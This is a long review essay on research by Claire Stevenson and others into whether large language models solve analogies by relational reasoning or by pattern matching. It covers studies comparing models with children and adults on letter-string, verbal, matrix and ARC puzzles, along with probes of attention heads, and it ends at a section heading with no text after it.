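# Claire Stevenson on whether large language models reason or match patterns

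## Stevenson's question and the dispute over GPT-3

Claire Stevenson is a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam who studies how people learn to solve analogies. For years her subjects were children. She now gives much the same puzzles to children, adults and large language models such as GPT-4o or Claude, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. She asks whether the models reason or match patterns. In this debate, pattern matching means succeeding only on problems that resemble familiar material, without grasping a structure that carries over to new material.

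In December 2025, after children aged 7 to 9 had outscored four AI models on letter puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets, Stevenson said in a University of Amsterdam (2025) news release that the models "primarily recognise patterns in situations they are already familiar with". The Dutch Research Council co-funded the study as part of a project titled "Learning to solve analogies: Why do children excel where AI models fail?" Not everyone accepts that the models fail. Since 2022 researchers have debated whether GPT-3 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, could reason by analogy, and much of what Stevenson tests comes from that debate.

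### From children's learning to artificial intelligence

Stevenson has a bachelor's degree in computer science but started her academic career in developmental psychology. She studied children's learning potential, which is what a child is capable of rather than what the child already knows. In an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *Research on AI in the spotlight* (2021), she gave an example of her puzzles: thirst is to drinking as bleeding is to bandage, wound, cutting, water or food? The answer is "bandage", because a bandage deals with bleeding as drinking deals with thirst, while "wound" and "cutting" are merely associated with bleeding. She later moved to the university's Psychological Methods group, where she began to ask how far algorithms could solve the same puzzles.

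Her view of AI at that time is clearest in *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?* (van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson, 2021). She and her co-authors returned to a 1980 editorial in which the AI researcher Roger Schank held that intelligence is all about generalisation. They took two requirements from the usual definitions of intelligence: the ability to solve all kinds of cognitive problems, and the ability to learn quickly how to deal with new situations. AI already solved many kinds of problem, they wrote, from chess to medical diagnosis, but it still had trouble with completely new situations. One of their examples was the Bongard problem, in which the solver sees two sets of figures and must find what distinguishes them. The best deep-learning model in a 2020 benchmark got 66% right, against about 90% for people, and a model built on a successful solver of matrix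 puzzles did little better than chance.

The three authors hedged this verdict. They called generalisation "still a weakness", but saw promising work on networks that reuse what they have learned on other tasks, or that learn from a single example. Stevenson was more categorical in the interview, saying that AI could produce solutions by abstract reasoning only after extensive training, and only in the areas it was trained in. Neither statement was based on tests of language models. The paper mentions GPT-3 mainly for the impressive text it produced.

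### How children come to solve analogies

A four-term analogy is a puzzle of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", where the answer is D. Stevenson's usual example is "horse belongs to stable as chicken belongs to what?" *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025), on which Stevenson is the senior author, describes the steps most psychologists agree on. The solver takes in what the words mean, looks for the relation between A and B (a horse is kept in a stable), applies that relation to C to get "chicken coop", and checks the result. Finding the relation and applying it to C is called relational mapping, which is what Stevenson counts as analogical reasoning.

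A four-year-old may well answer "egg" by association, giving something closely linked to C and ignoring A and B. Between roughly 4 and 8 years of age, children move from association to relational mapping, a change that psychologists call the relational shift. But children as young as three can solve picture analogies if they know the things involved and get clear instructions, while eye-tracking studies show that children up to 8 still tend to look first at C and sometimes skip A and B altogether. According to Johnson and colleagues, the change seems to be driven by growing knowledge of the world and better executive functions (holding several items in mind, and suppressing the answer that comes first). Children do better when an experimenter makes them start with A and B. Some adults still choose wrongly when the answer options include a tempting associate of C.

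This is why a developmental psychologist looks at errors as well as scores. Suppose one child says that chicken belongs to "egg" and another says "barn". Both are wrong, but the child who said "barn" has found the relation and lacks only the right word. A child can also give the right answer without finding the relation. In "body is to feet as tree is to roots", a child who thinks only about trees may say "roots" without ever considering the body. Because a high score can come from either association or mapping, researchers usually change the puzzle so that the two lead to different answers. Stevenson later tested language models this way, using verbal analogies.

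### What GPT-3 solved

The strongest early claim for the models came from three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with undergraduates on four kinds of analogy. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2023. By "emergent" they meant that the ability had appeared in a model trained to predict text, without direct training on such tasks. They also described its performance as "zero-shot", meaning that the model faced a new kind of problem without having trained on it.

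They wrote the matrix problems themselves so that none could have been in GPT-3's training data. A Digit Matrix is a grid of three rows and three columns with the last cell empty, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard visual test of reasoning. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. Harder versions combine up to three rules, or make one column out of the digits in the other two. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times the students' when it had to produce the answer and 6.27 times when it could choose from a list.

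The letter-string problems came from a tradition that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell began. In one example, a b c d changes to a b c e, and most people say that i j k l should then change to i j k m. Webb and colleagues made such problems harder by adding what they called generalisations, such as doubling every letter of the second string or reversing its order. GPT-3 again did better than the average of the 57 students who took part, mostly on problems without generalisations. The types of problem that were difficult for the students also tended to be difficult for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7. GPT-3 could also apply a rule about letters to words, changing "cold cool warm" into "cold cool hot". Its accuracy fell when the researchers left out a short introductory prompt or put the problem into a full sentence.

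GPT-3 matched or beat people on three sets of four-term verbal analogies and scored slightly lower on a fourth. It did worst on story analogies, in which the solver reads one story and decides which of two others is analogous to it. Only one of the two has the same pattern of cause and effect. Students clearly outperformed GPT-3, and 15 of the 54 chose correctly every time. When the stories came from different domains, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than chance. GPT-4 did better in an early test.

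The researchers also tested GPT-3 on open-ended problems. After reading a story about a general who splits an army to take a fortress, it worked out that a doctor could destroy a tumour with several weak rays instead of one strong ray. It could not work out how to move gumballs between two bowls with simple tools, a problem psychologists had designed for children, even though it could identify which parts of an analogous story matched which parts of the problem. Webb and colleagues attributed this failure to poor physical reasoning rather than poor mapping, a kind of defence they later used again.

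They drew a conclusion about what GPT-3 could do but left open how it did so, and allowed that its way of reasoning might be fundamentally unlike the human one. Holyoak (2025), in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, also says that the model looked like "one of the gang" on the test scores but may have used mechanisms unavailable to people, whose memory and attention have limits that a model's do not. That view is compatible with Stevenson's claim that children and models differ. A replication by de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, partly supported the claim about GPT-3. It used an open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the matrix and story results, but the model did not surpass people on letter strings.

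### Changed alphabets, matrices and stories

Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington objected to the word "zero-shot". In *Response* (2024), they pointed out that the UCLA group had conceded during peer review that GPT-3 might have seen letter-string problems, which appear on a number of web pages. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had, so Hodel and West changed the problems. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order above each puzzle, and made the solver move two letters along instead of one. A shuffled or invented alphabet like this is called a counterfactual alphabet, and it tests whether a solver depends on the familiar order.

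GPT-3's score fell below 10% on four of the six types of problem. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as they had on the ordinary alphabet, although the original paper's first author had expected them to struggle too. GPT-3 held up only when it had to delete a repeated letter or put given letters in order. As Hodel and West noted, neither task required it to find a new letter in the alphabet.

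Hodel and West also warned that scoring above or below people does not settle whether a model reasons. If adults outscore children on a reasoning test, nobody concludes that children cannot reason. The same warning applies to Stevenson's work. Hodel and West cared more about how much a model's score dropped from one version of a problem to the next.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) based their study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, on that comparison. Martha Lewis is an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, co-founded the letter-string tradition. They assumed that someone who has grasped the abstract rule should do about as well on a changed problem that needs the same rule. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with short prompts, along with people recruited online.

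For the letter strings, they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across all the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. For the matrices, they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, or replaced the digits with symbols. For the stories, they changed the order of the two candidates, and reworded the correct one so that its sentences no longer paralleled those in the source story.

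| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings without generalisations, all alphabets together | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Stories, correct answer first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, correct answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

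The moved blank is the most striking of these results. GPT-4 beat people on the original matrices and then lost 33 points because of a change that people did not mind at all. The symbol matrices point the other way. If GPT-4 had depended on familiar runs of digits, symbols should have hurt it, and they barely did. (This test left out the problems in which digits count up or down, since symbols have no natural order.)

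The story results are weaker evidence than they first appear. GPT-4's preference for the first answer is real, since Lewis and Mitchell found it in both the UCLA group's data and their own. But rewording lowered people's scores too, and GPT-4 still scored as well as they did. Its scores dropped more than people's did, though Lewis and Mitchell say 18 stories are too few to establish whether that difference is significant.

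People were not always robust either. Their accuracy on letter strings dropped to 36% with one generalisation and 26% with three, compared with 27% and 19.5% for GPT-4. Their scores also fell sharply with one generalisation and a symbol alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the simplest ordinary letter strings than the UCLA students had, so some of GPT-3's original lead depended on the comparison group.

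Lewis summed up the study in a February 2025 University of Amsterdam news release by saying that the models' reasoning was less about abstract understanding "and more about pattern matching". Lewis and Mitchell (2025) narrowed the scope in the final version of the paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. They replaced "Large Language Models" in the title with "GPT Models" and referred in the abstract to one prominent class of models. They had not tested models trained specifically for reasoning, or asked the GPT models to think step by step.

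### The reply about counting

The UCLA group answered in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) that the counterfactual alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, which takes exact counting, and that language models were known to count badly. Failure might therefore come from the counting rather than the analogy.

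To test this, they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run computer code. The preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), includes one of GPT-4's solutions in full. In the shuffled alphabet, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the question is what k w b f changes to. Without being told to use code or that positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote a few lines of code to look up the letters' positions, which were 12, 13, 14, 15 in the first sequence and 12, 13, 14, 17 in the second. It concluded that the last letter moves two places, applied this to f, and correctly answered k w b t.

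With code, GPT-4's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. Without code it got 21.7% right, and a version that had the code tool but was told not to use it got 22.5%, so the improvement came from using code. Step-by-step reasoning in words helped less and left GPT-4 below people. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right 10.8% of the time. They also looked at errors, much as Stevenson would, and found that 38% of GPT-4's wrong answers followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's data. They then tried a second shuffled alphabet, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, and got nearly the same result.

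This is good evidence that some difficulty in handling positions limited GPT-4's performance. But "human level" was a modest standard here. The error counts in the preprint add up to 50 wrong answers on 120 problems, including all 20 in which GPT-4 had to repair a sequence with one letter out of place, though in 16 of those 20 its answer followed a valid alternative rule.

Lewis and Mitchell had read the preprint and rejected its premise. They argued that anyone who understands what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet on the page can see that one letter follows another without knowing that it is the twenty-first. GPT-4 seemed to understand this, since it named the next letter correctly every time they asked. They added that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter strings to exclude arithmetic.

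GPT-4 could name the next letter but could hardly ever tell how far apart two letters were. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, but their findings may well both be right. Naming the next letter only requires reading off a list, while judging a distance requires working out how two given letters are related, which a solver of these puzzles must do before applying anything. Webb and colleagues treat this step as preparation that supplies the inputs to analogical reasoning. On Stevenson's definition, it looks more like the first half of the reasoning, because relational mapping starts with finding the relation between A and B. However, GPT-4 translated the letters into numbers without being told to, and people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones. This disagreement is largely about where analogy begins, so more test scores will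 probably not settle it.

### What the reply does not reach

Counting explains only some of Lewis and Mitchell's results, and it fits those for the shuffled alphabets best. It could also explain the results for the symbol alphabets, since code can index a list of symbols as easily as a list of letters, but the UCLA group did not test this.

Counting doesn't explain the results with the moved blank. The digits and rules stay the same, no alphabet has to be indexed, and GPT-4 could find the empty cell in nine cases out of nine. One could argue that moving the blank adds a demand incidental to the reasoning, as counting does. When the blank is in the last cell, a model that predicts text only has to continue from where the grid stops, but a blank in the middle forces it to use digits that come afterwards. Webb and colleagues don't make this argument, and it would need its own experiment. Counting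 also doesn't explain why GPT-4 favoured whichever story came first.

The critics never showed that GPT-3's success on the original matrices came from memory. The UCLA group had written those problems from scratch, and Hodel and West could reply only that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims zero-shot reasoning. A drop in accuracy also doesn't establish that a model is only matching patterns. GPT-4 still solved nearly half of the matrices with a moved blank, where the correct answer is one of very many possible strings of digits. That looks like an unreliable ability, and Lewis and Mitchell allow that the models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning.

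A third group, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), tested people and models on new tasks in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*. In one task, both had to work out, for example, why "horse" goes with four asterisks and "ant" with six exclamation marks (the number of legs determines the number of symbols, and whether the animal is a mammal determines which symbol is used). The best model matched people on every version of this task. In a companion task, irrelevant words and a changed order of examples impaired the models' performance more than people's. Musker and colleagues concluded that the models can reach human-level performance but probably by different means. They left open whether the failures on counterfactual alphabets showed a lack of analogical reasoning or difficulty with the task's other demands.

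Mitchell later co-authored *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the December 2025 announcement. Lewis and Stevenson belong to the same research group on analogy at NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study. Stevenson's alphabet experiment thus comes from the sceptical side of the dispute. It includes an alphabet made of symbols, the case on which the UCLA group had not tried code.

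## Do models associate words or map relations?

Pilot tests for Johnson and colleagues' study included the question "body is to feet as tree is to what?" Children aged 4 to 8 answered "roots" without hesitation, while language models tended towards answers like "leaves". Stevenson and her co-authors therefore expected models to solve verbal analogies by association, and they set out to test this on a much larger set of puzzles.

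### The verbal analogy study

The puzzles came from Prowise Learn, an online environment in which Dutch primary school children practise reading, writing and arithmetic. One of its games gives four-term analogies in Dutch (A is to B as C is to ?) with five possible answers. All five are associated with C, so a child who ignores A and B may be drawn to a wrong answer. Johnson and colleagues took the records of 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 on 872 puzzles and dropped 17 faulty puzzles, which left 855.

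They gave the same puzzles to eight models. The strongest were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The others were GPT-3, Aya, Command-R and two smaller models, RobBERT and XLM-V, which fill in missing words instead of writing text. They also recruited 120 Dutch-speaking adults, who each solved 30 puzzles, so about four adults solved each puzzle. The five weaker models did about as well as 12-year-olds, and the three strongest did about as well as adults.

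The researchers added a C-only test to find the puzzles that can be solved by association alone. One puzzle is "tripping is to falling as picking up is to what?", with the options clean, junk, mess, room and thrift store. Tripping results in falling and picking up results in a clean room, so the answer is "clean". In the C-only test, the solver sees just "picking up is to what?" and the options. The solver can then judge each option only by how strongly it goes with picking up, so a solver that still chooses "clean" didn't need the analogy. Some puzzles are easy to solve this way. For "pan is to cooking as pen is to writing", most people would probably say "writing" after seeing only "pen".

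The researchers then set aside the puzzles each model had solved from C alone and looked at how it did on the rest when given the full analogy.

| Model | Full analogy | C alone | Full analogy, on puzzles the model failed with C alone | 12-year-olds on those puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
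| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 49% |
| XLM-V | 59% | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% | 53% |
| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 31% | 47% | 52% |

### What the C-only test can show

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models "rely heavily on association like young children do". The C-only scores are weak evidence for this, because solving a puzzle from C alone shows that association is enough to solve it, not that the model used association when it also had A and B. Adults solved 57% of the puzzles from C alone, about as many as the three strongest models, so by the same inference adults would rely heavily on association too. The sets of puzzles that adults and models could solve this way also overlapped by 49% to 71%. Much of the result therefore seems to come from the puzzles themselves.

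The fourth column of the table is better evidence, and it suggests that the strongest models do more than associate words. Claude got all 343 of these puzzles wrong when it saw only C, but it got 80% of them right when it also saw A and B. The only other change was the order of the options, so Claude must have used A and B most of the time. Association misleads people on these puzzles. The 7-year-olds got 15% of them right, which is worse than guessing.

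In the published figures, Claude got about 90% of the full analogies right when it could solve the puzzle from C alone, and about 80% when it couldn't. A solver that relied heavily on association should show a much larger gap, as Aya does, with about 80% and 54%. Even Aya's gap probably overstates its use of association, because puzzles that are solvable from C may be easier in other ways too. The conclusion may well be right about Aya, but it is too broad for all eight models.

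A model could use A and B without relational mapping. Seeing "tripping" and "falling" might just make it more likely to choose words for outcomes, without it working out a relation and applying it to "picking up". Psychologists have proposed this kind of mechanism for children, called relational priming. Johnson and colleagues leave distinguishing it from mapping to future work.

### How the conclusion changed

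The first version of Johnson and colleagues' paper, from October 2023, was more critical of the models. The researchers tested six older models on 622 puzzles. The best two, GPT-3 and XLM-V, performed at about the level of 11-year-olds, and dropped to about the level of 10-year-olds on puzzles they couldn't solve from C alone. The researchers left out GPT-4 because it solved more than 70% from C alone. They suspected that it had learned the answers from their earlier tests of OpenAI models.

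This version also included an experiment that the final paper omits. The researchers swapped B and C, so that "key is to keyboard as page is to book" became "key is to page as keyboard is to book". GPT-3's score barely changed, from 55% to 50%. But the wrong options were still words associated with "page", which was no longer the third term, so they were much weaker distractors. The researchers then took 34 puzzles that both models had solved in either order but not from C alone, and replaced the wrong options with words associated with the new third term, such as "computer" and "piano" for "keyboard". GPT-3 now got 38% right and XLM-V got 29%, where guessing would give 20%.

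I think this is the best evidence for association in the study, since the models saw the full analogy and the new lures still drew them away from answers they had found before. But it comes from only 34 puzzles and two old models. In the 2023 version, Stevenson's group concluded that the findings were "evidence against emerging analogical reasoning". This directly contradicted Webb and colleagues, who had found GPT-3 about as good as adults on verbal analogies. Stevenson's group suggested that the earlier tests were easier, partly because they offered one wrong option instead of four and partly because nobody had designed those options to lure children.

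By 2025 the group was testing much stronger models, and it wrote that models can also solve analogies when association doesn't help. In the abstract, the group still claimed that models rely heavily on association, but acknowledged that this doesn't fully explain their performance.

### Lures, distance and mistakes

Johnson and colleagues also examined what makes a puzzle hard. Children and seven of the eight models did worse when a wrong option was closer in meaning to C than the right answer was. They also did worse on far analogies, whose two halves are distant in meaning ("wrench is to tool as sad is to mood"), than on near ones ("bowl is to dish as spoon is to silverware").

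Claude showed neither effect. Its low error rate doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4o made about as many errors and showed both effects. The other models' results are harder to interpret. Strong lures should hurt a solver that associates words, but both factors also make analogies harder for adults, who can map relations.

If models solved analogies as children do, they should also make the same mistakes. In the 2023 version, they sometimes did. Asked "pencil is to pencil case as sweater is to what?", both children and models most often answered "pants" instead of "closet". When GPT-3 was wrong, it chose children's most popular wrong answer 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four wrong options. In the final version, the models' errors were much more similar to one another's than to children's. The errors of GPT-4o and Gemini were somewhat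 similar to those of adults, although four adults per puzzle is too few to be sure. So the models seem mostly not to solve analogies as children do, but that difference doesn't by itself mean they reason less well.

### Picture puzzles and what happened to ARC

Multiple-choice errors give limited information because the solver can only pick from the options offered. In *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) used puzzles in which the solver must produce the whole answer. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The solver sees examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The originals are too hard for children, so Stevenson's group made eight simple puzzles with 3-by-3 grids and eight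 harder ones with 5-by-5 grids. Each puzzle had a single example, making it a four-term analogy in pictures.

Visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam solved the puzzles on tablets. After exclusions, the simple set had 144 participants and the harder one had 88, and the youngest participant was 3. The room was noisy and some parents helped their children. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

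On the simple set, children aged 3 to 5 averaged 17%, those aged 6 to 8 averaged 50%, those aged 9 to 11 averaged 74%, and people aged 12 and over averaged 80%. The 26 models averaged 33%. On the harder set, the three older groups averaged 56%, 74% and 65%, while 20 models averaged 12%. Both model averages include many weak models, and the GPT models did much better than most of the others.

Two raters sorted the wrong answers without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. Copying one of the grids was the most common error among children up to 8, and it was also common in models. Older children and adults more often made "concept errors", in which they had the right idea but, for example, moved a square too far or forgot to change its colour. Models rarely made these. They made more "matrix errors", which combine the grids mechanically, for instance by including every coloured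 square from A, B and C. Some models treated the colour codes as numbers, so that purple (6) minus teal (4) gave orange (2).

Opiełka and colleagues took this as a sign that the models fail to grasp the underlying concepts. One objection is that a solver given digits will be inclined to do arithmetic. They replied that GPT-4 Vision, which also saw pictures of the puzzles, still made many matrix errors. But GPT-4 Vision had received the digits as well, so it may also have been inclined to do arithmetic.

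Those scores are now out of date. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competitions, has since introduced a harder set of grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in 2025 solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. These systems were built for the competition, and Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt to each puzzle while solving it.

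General-purpose models are now also taking a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the solver in an interactive environment with no stated rules or goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up that carries forward only the notes the model saves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reported a score of 99.9% with a set-up that preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

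The 2024 scores don't establish a limit on what AI can do with such puzzles. The error analysis examined how models arrive at their answers, which a higher score doesn't show.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests don't allow definitive conclusions about the mechanism. Stevenson's group has therefore also looked inside models. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether a model represents a relation such as "opposite of" the same way however the question is posed, and whether that representation produces its answers.

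The researchers studied four open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models contain many attention heads, small components that move information between words. The researchers selected heads in two ways.

The first way is to look for heads that help produce the answer. Suppose a prompt contains the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by "clean → ?", where the answer is "dirty". The researchers change the examples to "house → cold" and "eagle → small", which no longer show that the answer should be an opposite. They then copy in one head's average activity from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. A head's score is this rise, averaged over many prompts. Adding up the activity of the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector.

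The second way is to look for heads that represent the relation consistently. The researchers wrote 1,050 prompts covering seven relations, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For each head, they measured how similar its activity was for every pair of prompts. They compared the result with an ideal pattern in which two prompts match if they share a relation and differ otherwise, whatever their format. They then added up the activity of the heads that best fit this pattern to get a concept vector.

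The two methods picked almost entirely different heads. In the larger Llama model, the two top-20 lists had no heads in common. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, while concept vectors grouped mainly by relation.

The researchers tested what the vectors do by giving the larger Llama model a prompt that mixed two tasks, finding opposites and translating into French, and ended with "salty → ?". Without an added vector, the model assigned a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for "opposite of" to the model's internal activity. The table shows which answers' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

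| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector also encoded the format of the prompts it came from. When it came from French prompts, it made the model more likely to produce the beginnings of French opposites, and when it came from multiple-choice prompts, the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely in each case. In a further test, concept vectors from English prompts made Spanish opposites more likely when the mixed prompt was in Spanish, so they don't just encode "give the opposite in English".

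Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models form abstract representations of relations, but that these are largely distinct from the components that drive their answers. Concept vectors had smaller effects overall, and almost none when the prompt didn't already contain the relation. The researchers suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function heads, which carry it out, or that they might be a backup that plays little part in normal use. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

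This result doesn't really support the claim that models only associate words. A function vector for opposites in multiple-choice form is specific to that format, but it still encodes the relation, while association in Stevenson's sense wouldn't use the relation at all. The result does suggest that a model can get the right answer without using its most abstract version of the relation, which might explain why a change of format sometimes leads it to a wrong answer.

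### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) at Korea University came closer to testing the association hypothesis directly in *The Curious Case of Analogies*. They used analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell". They kept only those for which the model could recall both facts, and dropped any that it could solve from "*1984* is to" alone or without seeing "Jane Austen". This filtering uses the same logic as the C-only test, but the researchers then looked inside three mid-sized open models.

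The researchers copied the model's internal state at a given word into a second prompt, which led the model to describe what that state contained. They did this for puzzles where association had failed. The states contained facts about the individual books and people whether or not the model solved the analogy, but the relation "author of" showed up much more often when it answered correctly.

Finding the relation wasn't always enough for the models to complete the analogy. When the researchers replaced the first pair in a failed analogy with a pair from a successful one, they corrected up to 38% of the errors. In the cases that remained, copying the internal state from the second term into the word "as" corrected up to another 38%. This second figure is an upper limit because it comes from the best combination of layers. People mostly struggle to find the relation and then apply it fairly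 easily, whereas these models often seemed to have the relation but fail to apply it. Lee and colleagues call the ability "emerging but limited", which seems about right for models of that size.

### The missing "next"

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier version of the Amsterdam work, included two relations that the 2026 paper leaves out, "previous" and "next". The researchers tested them with familiar lists, such as Monday → Tuesday, and with made-up sequences in which the answer stood just before or after an asterisk. They found no concept vector for either relation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit to the ideal pattern, the best head for these relations scored 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as "opposite of".

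The larger Llama model nevertheless got 98% right on the familiar lists and 62% on the made-up sequences, so it could evidently find the next item in a list without one shared representation of "next". Opiełka and colleagues argue that lacking such a representation hurts performance when the list is unfamiliar. On letter-string puzzles taken from Lewis and Mitchell, the model's accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters moved and zero with ten moved.

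The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The model already did poorly on these puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, there were only 20 prompts per alphabet, and no experiment tested whether giving the model a representation of "next" would make it succeed. The researchers also point out that they tested only two Llama models and that their method detects only linear representations, roughly those that appear as a consistent direction in the model's activity. A model could represent "next" in another form that the method would miss.

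## Children, adults and models on unfamiliar alphabets

If a model has no general representation of "next", it should struggle with an unfamiliar ordered list, even when it is given the list. Stevenson and colleagues tested whether models and people struggle in this way. They posted the first version of the study in 2024 and published it in 2026. They chose letter strings because verbal analogies can contain words that children don't know, and because AI models still had trouble with picture puzzles designed for children. Nobody had given letter-string analogies to children before.

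The children were 42 pupils aged 7 to 9 from one Dutch school. The 62 adults were recruited online and had an average age of 24. The researchers tried 15 models and reported the best one from each of four companies: Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma-2 27B. Each model took the test 54 times, with the letters shifted each time so the puzzles varied slightly.

### One puzzle in three alphabets

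Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in an invented list of keyboard symbols that begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. The researchers showed the alphabet in use each time. The first puzzle looked like this:

| Alphabet | Example | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | a b changes to a c | g h | g i |
| Greek | α β changes to α γ | ζ η | ζ θ |
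| Symbols | `* @` changes to `* %` | `~ $` | `~ {` |

In each row, the last item moves one place along. With the symbols, the solver has to check the list twice, to see that `%` comes after `@` and that `{` comes after `$`. The other puzzles involve doubling items, moving two places along, or moving one place back. In the last Latin puzzle, for example, c d changes to b d, so m m n n should change to l l n n.

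The researchers used Greek to test near transfer (applying a known rule to slightly unfamiliar material) and the symbols to test far transfer (applying it to very unfamiliar material). But Greek was unfamiliar only to the children. The models could already recite the alphabet by letter name (alpha, beta and so on), so the researchers gave them the names. Only the symbol list was new to both the children and the models.

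| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o and Llama did better than the children in the Latin alphabet, and the other two models did about as well as the children. In Greek, only Gemma was far behind the children. On the symbols, all four models scored well below them. The change in each group's scores is more informative than the ranking, because it doesn't depend on how able these particular children were. People's scores stayed level, while the models lost between 22 and 52 points.

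Practice may have helped people perform consistently across alphabets. The same five rules came up in the same order in every alphabet, so the children had already met each rule when they reached a new one. The researchers gave the models a similar opportunity by leaving the earlier puzzles and answers in the conversation. When they removed this history in a smaller check with 25 puzzles per alphabet, Claude's score on the symbols fell from 40% to 20%, while Llama's rose from 20% to 43%. Every model still did worse on symbols than on Latin letters, but the exact size of each model's drop is unreliable.

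### What the models could do with a new list

To find out which part of the task was hard, the researchers then showed the models an ordered list and asked which item came one or two places before or after a given item. The models often failed to find the item two places after but had little trouble with the item before. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring symbols.

The researchers also tested the models on each rule separately, asking, for instance, what h changes to if d changes to c. The models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet, and they could repeat items in any alphabet. With the symbols, some could move one place forwards, but all four had trouble moving backwards or two places forwards.

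The difference between these two tests is probably the most useful result in the paper. A model could usually name the symbol before `#` when asked directly, but it often failed when it saw one symbol change to the one before it in the alphabet and had to change another symbol the same way. Unlike the direct question, the puzzle requires the solver to find the relation. There were only five trials per rule, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.

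Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models don't apply the idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence to a new list. This fits the results for single rules, since finding the previous symbol requires knowing the order, while repeating a symbol doesn't. They also point out that models learn by predicting the next piece of text, which might explain why moving forwards is easier. Their claim that the models can't represent a new alphabet even in the direct-question test is too strong, because the models could usually find the previous item in that test.

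### Reordering the symbols

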